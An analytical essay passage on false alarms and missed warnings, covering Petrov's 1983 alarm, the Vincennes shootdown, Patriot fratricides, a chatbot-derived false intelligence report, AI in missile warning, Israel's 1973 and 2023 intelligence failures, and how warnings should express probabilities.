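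On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-warning forces, described the alarm in the early 1990s, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on Petrov's word.

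The evidence for Petrov's reasoning comes almost entirely from interviews he gave 15 years or more after the event. He said that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also called his decision a 50-50 guess, and that modesty makes him more believable. But nobody can check what he thought in those minutes, and people tend to give neater reasons for a decision once they know it was right.

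The claim that he prevented a nuclear war assumes that his superiors would have launched on the satellite warning alone. They might well have waited to see whether radar confirmed it. The danger was real, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very bad. But no published record shows what the leadership would have done.

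The radar evidence was the strongest check on the alarm of his three reasons once enough time had passed for missiles to come over the horizon. Before then, the radar screen would have been empty in a real attack too. The number of missiles was good evidence against an all-out first strike, but it was no evidence against an accidental launch or a small attack meant to destroy command posts.

### Did the *Vincennes* crew reject a correct identification?

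On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew failed to recognise this. If so, this was a disastrous case of people overruling a machine that was right.

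The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of that. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, but it could not identify the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to identify it. The first label on the track was "unidentified assumed hostile", in keeping with regional instructions to treat every aircraft from Iran that way.

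The crew also had a machine reading that pointed to an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. Flight 655 was sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft can send. One operator's set briefly showed a code in Mode II, a military mode, and intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The operator had aimed the set at the area around Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, which Iran's air force also used. The set did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main radar system held only the Mode III code.

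So the crew accepted a misleading reading from one device and overlooked correct readings from another. It makes little sense to call that either automation bias or algorithm aversion.

The clearest failure was in the altitude reports. Those reaching the captain, Will Rogers, were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. One operator then began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without checking them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the operators. Three other crew members supported the report, but investigators couldn't establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. They may have relied on what they heard the operator shout, so the four accounts may amount to one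 source.

Medical experts suggested that the error came from "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive evidence that contradicts their expectation. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove what the operator saw, and the experts arrived after the hearings had closed. The display made the error easier to miss because the large screens Rogers was watching couldn't show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended studying a simple "ascending" or "descending" label.

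Someone asked whether the aircraft could be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for it in the published flight schedule and found nothing. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late, by 27 minutes according to the inquiry. Failing to find the flight under those conditions was poor evidence against an airliner, but the crew seem to have treated it as a reason to rule one out. Aboard a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, the aircraft was judged not hostile, but only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

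Crowe defended Rogers on the grounds that Rogers could suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and that the proof never came. But Crowe's own memo shows how hard proof would have been to find. He argued that an attacker might use Mode III, fly in a civilian air corridor, or attack from 13,000 feet. Each point is fair on its own. Air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, so being in one made the aircraft at most about twice as likely to be an airliner. However, the corridor, a civilian-type code and a steady climb together were considerably stronger evidence of an airliner than the corridor alone.

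If nothing on the screen could count as evidence against an attack, only a reply from the pilot could save the aircraft. He didn't respond to the ship's nine warnings, five of which went out on a military distress frequency. It would have been useful to decide, while there was still time, what would count against an attack, with a rule such as "If it is still climbing at 15 miles, treat it as an airliner unless something else changes." An F-14 could have exploited this rule by continuing to climb, so a captain might reasonably reject it. But he would then at least know that he was prepared to shoot down an airliner that behaved normally and didn't answer.

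Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, partly because he had no electronic evidence that it was a fighter. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats throughout the four minutes in which he knew about the aircraft. The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, while General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crist's admission carries more weight because he, like Crowe, was judging his own forces and approved of the decision to fire.

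### Patriot crews who confirmed the machine's mistakes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In both cases, the system misclassified the aircraft and people accepted the classification. Kahn and colleagues draw on a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which criticized how the Army operated Patriot as well as the system's displays and software. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. In some of the incidents, the system needed a person's approval to fire, and the person gave it.

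Britain's Ministry of Defence held its own inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's transponder wasn't answering. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery was operating alone without its full communications equipment, so they had little access to the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

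A crew's approval adds almost no protection when the crew has no other source of information. They could see that the system had identified a missile and that the transponder was silent, but the system had already taken both into account. A telephone line to someone with a different radar would have been more useful than a second person looking at the same screen.

Base rates made the problem worse. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. But Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Holding fire would have been right for the Tornado, but the Army had wanted fast reactions because waiting might have been fatal against a real missile. Even when the default is to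 fire, crews have a reason to wait if the target is flying slowly enough to be a friendly aircraft or is on a path that no missile would take.

### How a chatbot's error became an intelligence report

Officials had the least reason to hurry in the most recent case. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report during the war with Iran had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship. According to ynet's summary of CNN's findings, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and discovered the mistake.

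An analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report and circulated the report.

Using AI a second time added no evidence, but it probably made the error much more convincing. Readers know that a chatbot's answer may be wrong, but they associate a standard report with an analyst who has read the sources, weighed them and chosen the words carefully. The format was a rough sign of that work when it took some effort to produce. Once software can produce it in seconds, an analyst may not have done that work. Reformatting can also remove details, such as a hedged phrase or an odd inference, that would have made an experienced reader suspicious.

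Suppose that one cargo in 10,000 contains parts for nuclear weapons, and that a chatbot flags all of these, but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless cargoes. Only about 9% of the flagged cargoes would contain such parts. If readers have found nine in ten official reports to be correct, and trust the chatbot as much, they will put the chance at 90%.

A commander who sees boarding teams assembling and aircraft taking off may mistake this response for confirmation, assuming that several people have checked the intelligence when they are all acting on the same report. To prevent this, a report could mark which findings came from AI and name the person who checked them against the original source. In this case, the source was a manifest, and rereading it would almost certainly have taken less time than preparing a raid.

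CNN's account of the case relies on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine this and another reported AI failure. Until an inspector publishes findings, the account rests on much weaker evidence than that of the *Vincennes*, where investigators had the ship's data tapes.

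### Would these lessons make people miss a real attack?

All six alarms were false. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right each time, so we can't tell from these cases whether people judged well or were just in the habit of disbelieving alarms. The same problem applies to Petrov's reputation, since an officer who ignored a real attack for the same reasons would be remembered for the mistake. [Real attacks that people missed](#) provide a comparison with these cases.

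An earlier case of waiting too long also contributed indirectly to the *Vincennes* disaster. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with missiles. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait until they were shot at before firing, and Rogers, the captain of the *Vincennes*, was following that guidance.

A better test of a check is what it would have shown if the attack had been real. In 1979, the satellites would have detected the heat of hundreds of rocket motors, so the check that exposed the false alarm would also have confirmed a real attack. If an F-14 had been diving, the altitude readout would have shown it descending. Petrov's argument from the number of missiles fails this test for a small attack, because he would have dismissed a real one as a false alarm.

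Officers reacted less strongly to the false alarm of 6 June 1980 than to the one on 3 June, although the data were almost identical. The records don't show why. If they were calmer because the sensors again detected nothing, their reasoning was sound and they would have reacted to a real attack. But if they discounted the second alarm because the first had been false, they were right only by luck. Crews could practise judging each alarm by the sensors rather than by the last alarm, in exercises that mix simulated faults with simulated attacks. Instructors would mark a wrongly dismissed attack as severely as a wrongly believed fault.

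When there is no time to finish checking an alarm, what an officer should do depends on how much would be lost by waiting. Governments can reduce that loss in advance. A country whose bombers can disperse and whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait and still retaliate. But Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that in the late 1970s the option of launching while under attack weakened the requirement in American planning to confirm the attack first. Land-based missiles on high alert put leaders under the most pressure, because they must launch those missiles before the incoming warheads arrive or risk losing them.

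The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that was supposed to guarantee retaliation even if a strike killed the leadership. If nuclear weapons were exploding and they had lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the remaining missiles. Nuclear explosions are much harder to misidentify than a flash of heat seen from space, so such a system could make it easier for leaders to wait. It also left the decision to very few people and a lot of automation, which worried Blair.

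### Plans for AI in missile warning

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose software that would combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of missile and space threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the software should issue alerts with a confidence score and display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably two. It should be able to run with analysts taking part in each decision, with people only supervising, and fully automatically. The software is a plan, not a system in use, and Peck does not describe any role for it in ordering a nuclear strike.

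In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) gives arguments for and against using AI in missile warning. AI could sort through more sensor data than people can read in a crisis, compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and recognise when a sensor is behaving strangely. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was already developing software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. But Agahi argues that a system may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat, and that officials may rely too much on the system's assessment.

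There is a strong case for using software to detect faults, because many of the known false alarms had technical causes. Software that compared NORAD's display with the sensors could have caught the mismatch in 1979 and 1980 almost at once. It would hardly have needed AI, since a simple rule could have flagged 200 missiles on the display when the sensors had detected none. A false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds would be harder to catch. A model trained on past launches and faults may do badly on a new kind of fault, and it has no real attack on North America to learn from.

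Saving a few seconds is less useful in nuclear warning than in missile defence. A Patriot crew with one minute to act could use the extra time. In 1979, the data reached the screens quickly and officers spent their six minutes deciding whether to believe them, so seeing the same data three seconds sooner would have made no difference.

Combining the sources creates a risk that Agahi doesn't discuss. An officer needs to know whether a confidence score of 95% means that satellites and radars both detect missiles, or that one sensor detects them with high confidence and the software has given little weight to the other detecting nothing. Including intelligence reports makes the score harder to interpret, because an officer who has already read them may count them twice. A false report like the one about the Chinese ship could also raise the score.

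The Pentagon could keep most of the benefits by requiring the software to show the evidence from each type of sensor separately, along with whether that sensor is working and whether it should have detected anything yet. It should also keep direct lines from the sensors to the command posts that bypass the new software. Otherwise, a fault in the software could put the same false attack on every screen, and officers would have no quick way to tell that it was false.

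## When the system is silent or the warning is not believed

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and Hamas attacked it from Gaza on 7 October 2023. These attacks were real, unlike those reported at NORAD and aboard the *Vincennes*. Both times, sources that reported nothing had reassured Israel's leaders, and junior analysts had given warnings that their superiors did not believe.

### How much silence proves

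An analyst can apply Bayes' rule to silence in the same way as to an alarm:

> odds after silence = odds before it × (miss rate ÷ share of quiet periods without an alarm)

Suppose tension on a border puts the chance of an attack this week at 5%. A sensor gives warning of 95% of attacks and a false alarm in 1% of quiet weeks. If it stays silent, the odds fall by a factor of about 20, and the chance of an attack drops to 0.3%. That figure assumes the enemy has left the sensor alone. The next table repeats the calculation for an enemy who might disable or deceive it first.

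| Chance that an attacker would disable or deceive the sensor | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 4.6% |
| Certain | 5% |

Even a 10% chance of sabotage almost triples the remaining risk. To make this adjustment, the analyst only needs to judge whether an attacker could sabotage the system and would want to, even if there is no sign of tampering.

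Operators can notice when a sensor has been disabled because it usually stops sending data, whereas a deceived sensor keeps sending normal readings. Suppose technical faults cut off the sensor in one in 500 weeks without an attack, while attackers cut it off in half of their attacks. Losing contact then multiplies the odds of an attack by 250, raising its probability from 5% to 93%. Operators will miss this evidence if their screens look the same whether the sensor has detected nothing or stopped working.

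Silence also proves little if the sensor could not have detected the attack yet. Israel had spent $1.5 billion on a wall with sensors around Gaza. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) points out that even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' notice. The lack of alarms on the evening of 6 October was therefore no evidence about whether an attack would come the next morning. When the attack began, Hamas cut the sensors' power or destroyed them.

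Other sources gave no warning because nobody was monitoring them. In 2021, according to Hanauer and Connell, Israeli military intelligence stopped collecting signals from Gaza overnight and at weekends. It also stopped intercepting Hamas's walkie-talkie traffic, which officers considered a waste of effort. The attack came early on a Saturday. Israeli intelligence also shelved an informant's tip about a major attack because it expected more intelligence to arrive if the plan came close to being carried out. That reasoning is sound only if collectors are likely to obtain the later intelligence, and the cuts to collection had made this less likely.

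### October 1973: an expensive alert and switched-off devices

According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, believed before the 1973 war that Egypt would not fight until it had long-range aircraft that could destroy the Israeli air force and Scud missiles that could deter Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt. Aman also believed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. People trusted this theory partly because it had been right for years. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without the aircraft.

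In the spring of 1973, Egyptian preparations looked serious enough for Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, to order a partial mobilisation, which is often said to have cost around $10 million. Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, thought war unlikely, and when no war came he looked like the better judge. Historians commonly cite this alert as an example of the cry-wolf effect, because Israel's leaders hesitated to mobilise again in October.

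One peaceful spring was weak evidence that Zeira's judgment was better than Elazar's. Suppose Elazar had put the chance of war at 20% and Zeira had put it at 2%. Peace would then have been 80% likely on Elazar's estimate and 98% likely on Zeira's, so the peaceful outcome favoured Zeira by a factor of only about 1.2. Sadat also gave conflicting accounts of whether he had meant to attack that spring, so the alert may not have been a false alarm.

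Egypt's repeated exercises near the Suez Canal gave Aman a ready explanation for the build-up in early October. Zeira interpreted the signs "as data of a drill", according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. The troops, bridging equipment and radio traffic were consistent with either an exercise or an attack. The hurried departure of Soviet advisers' families from Egypt and Syria on 4 and 5 October was much better evidence, because they had no reason to leave for an exercise.

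Israel also had secret listening devices in Egypt, the "special means", meant to give early warning of war. From June 1973, operators turned them on only for tests of a few hours every few weeks, so that Egypt would not discover them. Only Zeira could order them into use, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. The officer in charge of collection repeatedly asked him to do so, and he refused. *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, an Israel Hayom article on Zeira's declassified testimony, reports that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan may have received a misleading answer when he asked about the devices.

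Suppose Dayan thought there was a 10% chance of war and believed that working devices would detect preparations 80% of the time. Hearing nothing from them would have lowered his estimate to about 2%. With the devices off, he should have stayed at 10%. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz examines whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors and whether the devices would have given warning in time. But the arrangement was flawed even if Zeira was honest. It made sense to protect the devices by leaving them off until war seemed near, but the only person who could switch them on was among the least convinced that war was coming.

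Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command's intelligence branch, wrote in the first days of October that the exercise could be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the warning on. Israel's leaders became seriously worried only shortly before the attack. The night before it, a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day. Israel began a large mobilisation in the morning, a few hours before Egypt and Syria struck at 2 p.m.

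### October 2023: signs that had appeared before

More than a year before the 2023 attack, Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass ground invasion, which Israel called "Jericho Wall". In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, reported that elite Hamas battalions were training twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer dismissed this as a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When the non-commissioned officer raised the alarm again in late September, he put off discussing it until after the holiday of Sukkot, and Hamas attacked the morning after the holiday ended.

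Surveillance soldiers, most of them young women who watched the border through cameras, had seen some of the same preparations. They reported people coming to the fence with maps and digging holes, at first once or twice a week, then almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell write that a superior told some of them the people were farmers, and that a senior commander threatened one soldier with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

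On the night before the Hamas invasion, the Israeli army received at least five warning signs, including movements among Hamas's rocket units. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes the military's inquiry into how officers interpreted them. The best-known sign was that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Intelligence officials reassured commanders that this had happened before, and the army did not issue even its lowest-level intelligence alert.

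Accounts differ on how often this had happened, which affects how reassuring it was. Officials said that night that such activity occurred every few weeks, according to Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the security service Shin Bet counted 45 cards and found that a similar number had come on at the same time a year earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a major raid on an ordinary night was 1 in 3,000, and that Hamas was certain to activate the cards before one.

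| How often the cards came on without an attack | Chance of a raid that night |
|---|---:|
| Every three weeks | 0.7% |
| Once a year | 11% |

"It has happened before" is a good reason to expect another false alarm, but it doesn't bring the chance back down to 1 in 3,000 in either case. By the cost rule, even a 0.7% chance could justify waking the 671 soldiers assigned to the Gaza Division over the holiday. A battalion commander who fought that morning later said one hour's warning would have made all the difference. Officers also needed a log of past activations to know which row of the table applied, and the conflicting accounts suggest they relied on memory.

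The calm before the attack was also misleading. Gazans had rioted at the fence on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was so calm that a duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his daily report. Israeli spotters saw no suspicious movement beyond the fence that night, according to Israel Hayom's *The signs were there* (2024). They would also have seen nothing if attackers were staying indoors until the last moment. Grabo would have counted a sudden calm as a possible indication in itself.

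Few people saw all the signs together. Officers withheld some of them from soldiers and commanders because a visible alert might have shown Hamas that Israel was monitoring it. The same concern had kept the listening devices off in 1973. The inquiry concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources, and that anyone who had seen all the signs would probably have issued an alert.

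### Missed, doubted or explained away

Accounts of both failures give three competing explanations, each with a different remedy. If analysts missed the attack, the agency needs better collection. If they warned and nobody believed them, it needs a way for junior staff to reach leaders. If officers used a theory to explain the signs away, more information or warnings may not help, because officers will interpret those through the same theory.

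| | October 1973 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysts missed it** | Some did; the best listening devices were mostly off | Most did; Unit 8200 did not follow lower-ranking Hamas commanders |
| **Analysts warned and superiors doubted them** | Several people inside Aman | One Unit 8200 officer, some colleagues and many surveillance soldiers |
| **A theory explained the signs away** | Egypt would not fight without new aircraft, so the build-up was an exercise | Hamas wanted calm and feared assassinations, so its activity was training or self-defence |

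In an interview in Milshtein's *50 years and one day* (2026), Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 failure, says that many people inside military intelligence gave warnings in 1973 that Zeira ignored, while in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Hanauer and Connell give more weight to the people who did warn in 2023, and argue that leaders refused to accept what they were told.

The theory probably did the most damage in both years, because it also explains much of the rest. Believing that Hamas wanted calm made it reasonable to move collectors elsewhere and to treat a training exercise as a show. It also affected how severe an attack officers thought possible. Ynetnews, reporting on the army's inquiries, says Southern Command's worst case was about 70 attackers from two places, whereas about 5,000 crossed the border. Under the cost rule, officers who expect a small raid need a much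 higher probability before they act, so even an officer who correctly judged the chance of an attack could have chosen to wait.

The army's own review supports this reading. In November 2025, a panel of experts under retired general Sami Turgeman published its main findings from 25 earlier inquiries. *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* (Lappin, 2025) quotes the official summary as stating that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". The panel listed six causes, including a wrong conception of Hamas and a failure to engage with the invasion plan. A former officer told Lappin that the panel had described what went wrong without explaining why. The officer blamed a doctrine that relied on deterring enemies instead of defeating them.

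These findings come mostly from organisations judging themselves. On 25 November 2026, Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a bill to create an independent state commission, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026).

Any new commission should also count the earlier warnings that were not followed by an attack. Without that count, nobody can say how much belief the Unit 8200 officer's reports deserved when she wrote them. Even if her superior doubted her, a check that took little effort could have been ordered, such as having analysts look for each step of the captured plan.

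### Are such failures inevitable?

The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. In most famous cases, he wrote, somebody had the evidence but leaders misinterpreted it. Evidence of an attack is usually ambiguous, so people fill the gaps with what they already believe. They can't stop doing this, because those beliefs are right most of the time and nobody could sort through the reports without them.

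Betts also argued that each remedy creates its own problems. If analysts assume the worst, they produce expensive false alarms and leaders stop listening. If leaders hear several competing views, they can pick the one they prefer. Appointing an official devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view soon becomes a ritual that everyone discounts. He thought reform could improve the odds a little, but states also had to prepare to survive being surprised.

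Israel's experience since 1973 is close to a test of Betts's view that intelligence failures are inevitable. After the 1973 war, Aman set up a devil's advocate unit, and the government strengthened analysis in other agencies so that leaders would not depend on Aman alone. Generations of officers studied the failure. Israel was still caught by surprise when Hamas attacked in October 2023, much as Betts would have expected.

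Some scholars think he was too pessimistic. Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), argued that leaders do respond when the intelligence is good enough. He contrasted Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned where the Japanese would strike and the navy set an ambush. Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compared intelligence failures with attacks that authorities prevented. He found that preventing an attack required precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen, and that general strategic warnings rarely helped.

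The 2023 attack fits Dahl's account better than Levite's. Israel had obtained a remarkably precise plan for the attack, though not its date, and the officers who read it thought Hamas incapable of carrying it out. Bar-Joseph's work on 1973 raises another objection, that particular people made avoidable mistakes, such as leaving the devices off. This is compatible with Betts's argument, because a country that faces many enemies for many decades will almost certainly be surprised at some point, but that doesn't excuse any particular surprise. The near certainty of being surprised is a good reason to keep enough troops on a border to survive the first hours of an attack without any warning.

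Hanauer and Connell recommend structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for testing assumptions. They cite a RAND study in which reports that used these techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. That might have helped against a rigid theory, but analysts can consider more outcomes without judging their probabilities well. In the detainee experiment, analysts who used one such technique were no more accurate than those who didn't.

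### Putting the warning into words and numbers

At 3:03 a.m. on 7 October, Shin Bet told other security bodies that the phone activity and additional signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity". The message was correct, and it reached people who could act. But "could" can mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and a reader who already expected an exercise could easily read it as 1%. The service's head later sent a team south, but it was far too small to stop the attack.

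American analysts discovered this problem in 1951, when an official estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

Many agencies now use a fixed list of terms, each with a range of probabilities. A list makes writers more consistent, but readers may not remember the ranges. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), David Mandel and Daniel Irwin tested such a list on 1,202 people. Readers understood numbers better than words, and adding the words to the numbers did not help further.

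Lists of probability terms are least useful for rare events. Britain's list, the Probability Yardstick, uses "remote chance" for anything up to about 5%. Yet by the cost rule, a chance well below 5% can justify a precaution such as quietly dispersing aircraft. An analyst whose estimate has risen from 0.1% to 4% has found something very important, but would still have to report it as a "remote chance".

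Analysts sometimes resist numerical probabilities because they seem too precise. The best evidence on whether analysts can use them well comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), in which Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, with probabilities closer to 50% than their knowledge justified. They were more underconfident in forecasts that mattered more for policy. Moving the probabilities away from 50% made the forecasts more accurate.

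A 2018 follow-up by the same researchers, with a larger set of forecasts, reached similar conclusions. Both studies are good evidence that analysts can attach numbers to ordinary political questions, but they don't show that analysts can tell a 0.1% chance of invasion from a 4% chance. A forecaster who gave a zero chance of a Hamas invasion every night for eight years would have had an almost perfect average score despite missing the invasion when it came.

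### Separating likelihood from confidence

The probability of an attack is different from the strength of the evidence for that probability. Under American analytic standards, analysts should not combine the two in one sentence, because readers confuse "we have low confidence" with "it is unlikely".

Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an attack at 5%. One bases this on 200 similar crises, ten of which ended in war. The other has a single informant, who is equally likely to be honest or a fraud. If he is honest, the chance is 10%, and if he is a fraud, it is close to zero. A leader who must decide immediately should treat the two estimates alike. If the leader can wait a few hours, checking the informant could move the second estimate to 10% or nearly zero, while more research would hardly change the first. Low confidence is therefore mainly a reason to collect more evidence quickly,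 rather than to do nothing.

Like a missile-warning display, a written warning should also say whether each silent source was working and would have detected an attack by now.

### Saying what a machine contributed

In 2023 and 2024, Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how senior officials judge intelligence that analysts produce partly with AI. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), they spoke to 30 analysts and officials in interviews or focus groups. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a simulated threat to an election, using invented results from a plausible AI classifier.

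The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted the AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they trusted it more when conventional sources agreed. They were willing to use its findings as a reason to investigate, but not as the only basis for a drastic decision. Their technical knowledge varied so much that the experts dominated parts of the discussion. One participant said they knew too little about AI to feel confident making any decision.

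The cost rule recommends using an uncertain finding to start an investigation. But the exercise had no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source, so it can't show whether the extra scrutiny was excessive. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful. Their preference for corroboration from a conventional source is sensible only if that source is independent, and an analyst's report based on the same intercepts would not be independent.

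Most people in the study thought that a final report usually needs to mention only that analysts used AI. Too much detail could overload readers or lead them to give the tool more weight than other sources. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts combine a model's accuracy and its past consistency into one confidence rating, use that rating when wording the assessment, and provide more technical detail on request. That keeps reports readable, but when the event is rare, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust its alarms. A leader would learn more from two probabilities, such as "20% with the classifier's finding and 5% without it".

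The study's scenario involved a classifier, whose output readers can recognise as a machine's. Language models have since made a machine's contribution harder to recognise. In the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake reached readers in the format of an official intelligence report. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. Officials might also ask for less because they don't know AI was used.

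AI can also affect a warning long before anyone writes it. According to Israel National News, Roni Numa, the retired general who heads the army's investigation of the Jericho Wall plan, said in 2026 he was shocked that some serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and understood the culture. He did not say that this had caused the failure. But if software transcribes the calls and picks out the important ones, an analyst may never learn of a conversation that a trained listener would have found alarming. A report that mentions AI only when it produced a finding would omit this earlier use.

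A short warning can contain all of this. For an imaginary border, it might read:

> We put the chance of a raid before noon at about 5%, up from less than 0.1% yesterday. Our confidence is low because the estimate depends mainly on phone activity that has occurred twice in the past year without a raid. Cameras show nothing, but we would not expect them to yet. Software selected the 40 intercepts, and an Arabic speaker has listened to six of them. Without the intercepts, our estimate would be 1%. If vehicles leave the northern depot before 5 a.m., we would raise it above 50%.

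A commander who read this could still do nothing, but would at least have to decide that a 5% chance of a raid was acceptable.

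## Presenting alarms and testing analysts together with the system

The imaginary border warning included a probability, the reason for it, and what the silent cameras could have seen. Analysts' own software often shows them less, perhaps only a red label and the word "high". A designer can change what an alarm shows without changing the detector, and experiments suggest that people then act differently. But few of those experiments tested working analysts, and one had no human participants.

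### Two levels or several

A yes-or-no alarm discards most of what the system has measured. A likelihood alarm keeps some of it by using several levels, such as "caution" and "warning". The next table shows what happens if the designer reserves "warning" for the highest scores. It uses the system with a *d′* of 3, set to catch 95% of events, and covers 100 events and 100,000 quiet days, or about one event per 1,000 days.

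| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **One alarm for everything** | 95 | 8,770 | 1% |
| **Warning** | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| **Caution** | 45 | 8,635 | 0.5% |

With two alarm levels, analysts know to check the 185 warnings first, whereas a single alarm gives them no reason to check one case before another. But 45 of the 100 events set off only a caution, so analysts who learned to ignore cautions would miss half of all events instead of 5%.

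In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey, people dividing their attention between two tasks trusted a likelihood alarm more than a yes-or-no alarm, complied with it more, and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check the raw data. In the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, however, a three-level alert did no better than a two-level one. Real conflicts were so common in those experiments that the two-level alert was usually right, so a third level may have had little to add. If so, alarms with several levels should help most where nearly all alarms are false, as long as someone still reads the lower-level alerts.

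### Numerical confidence

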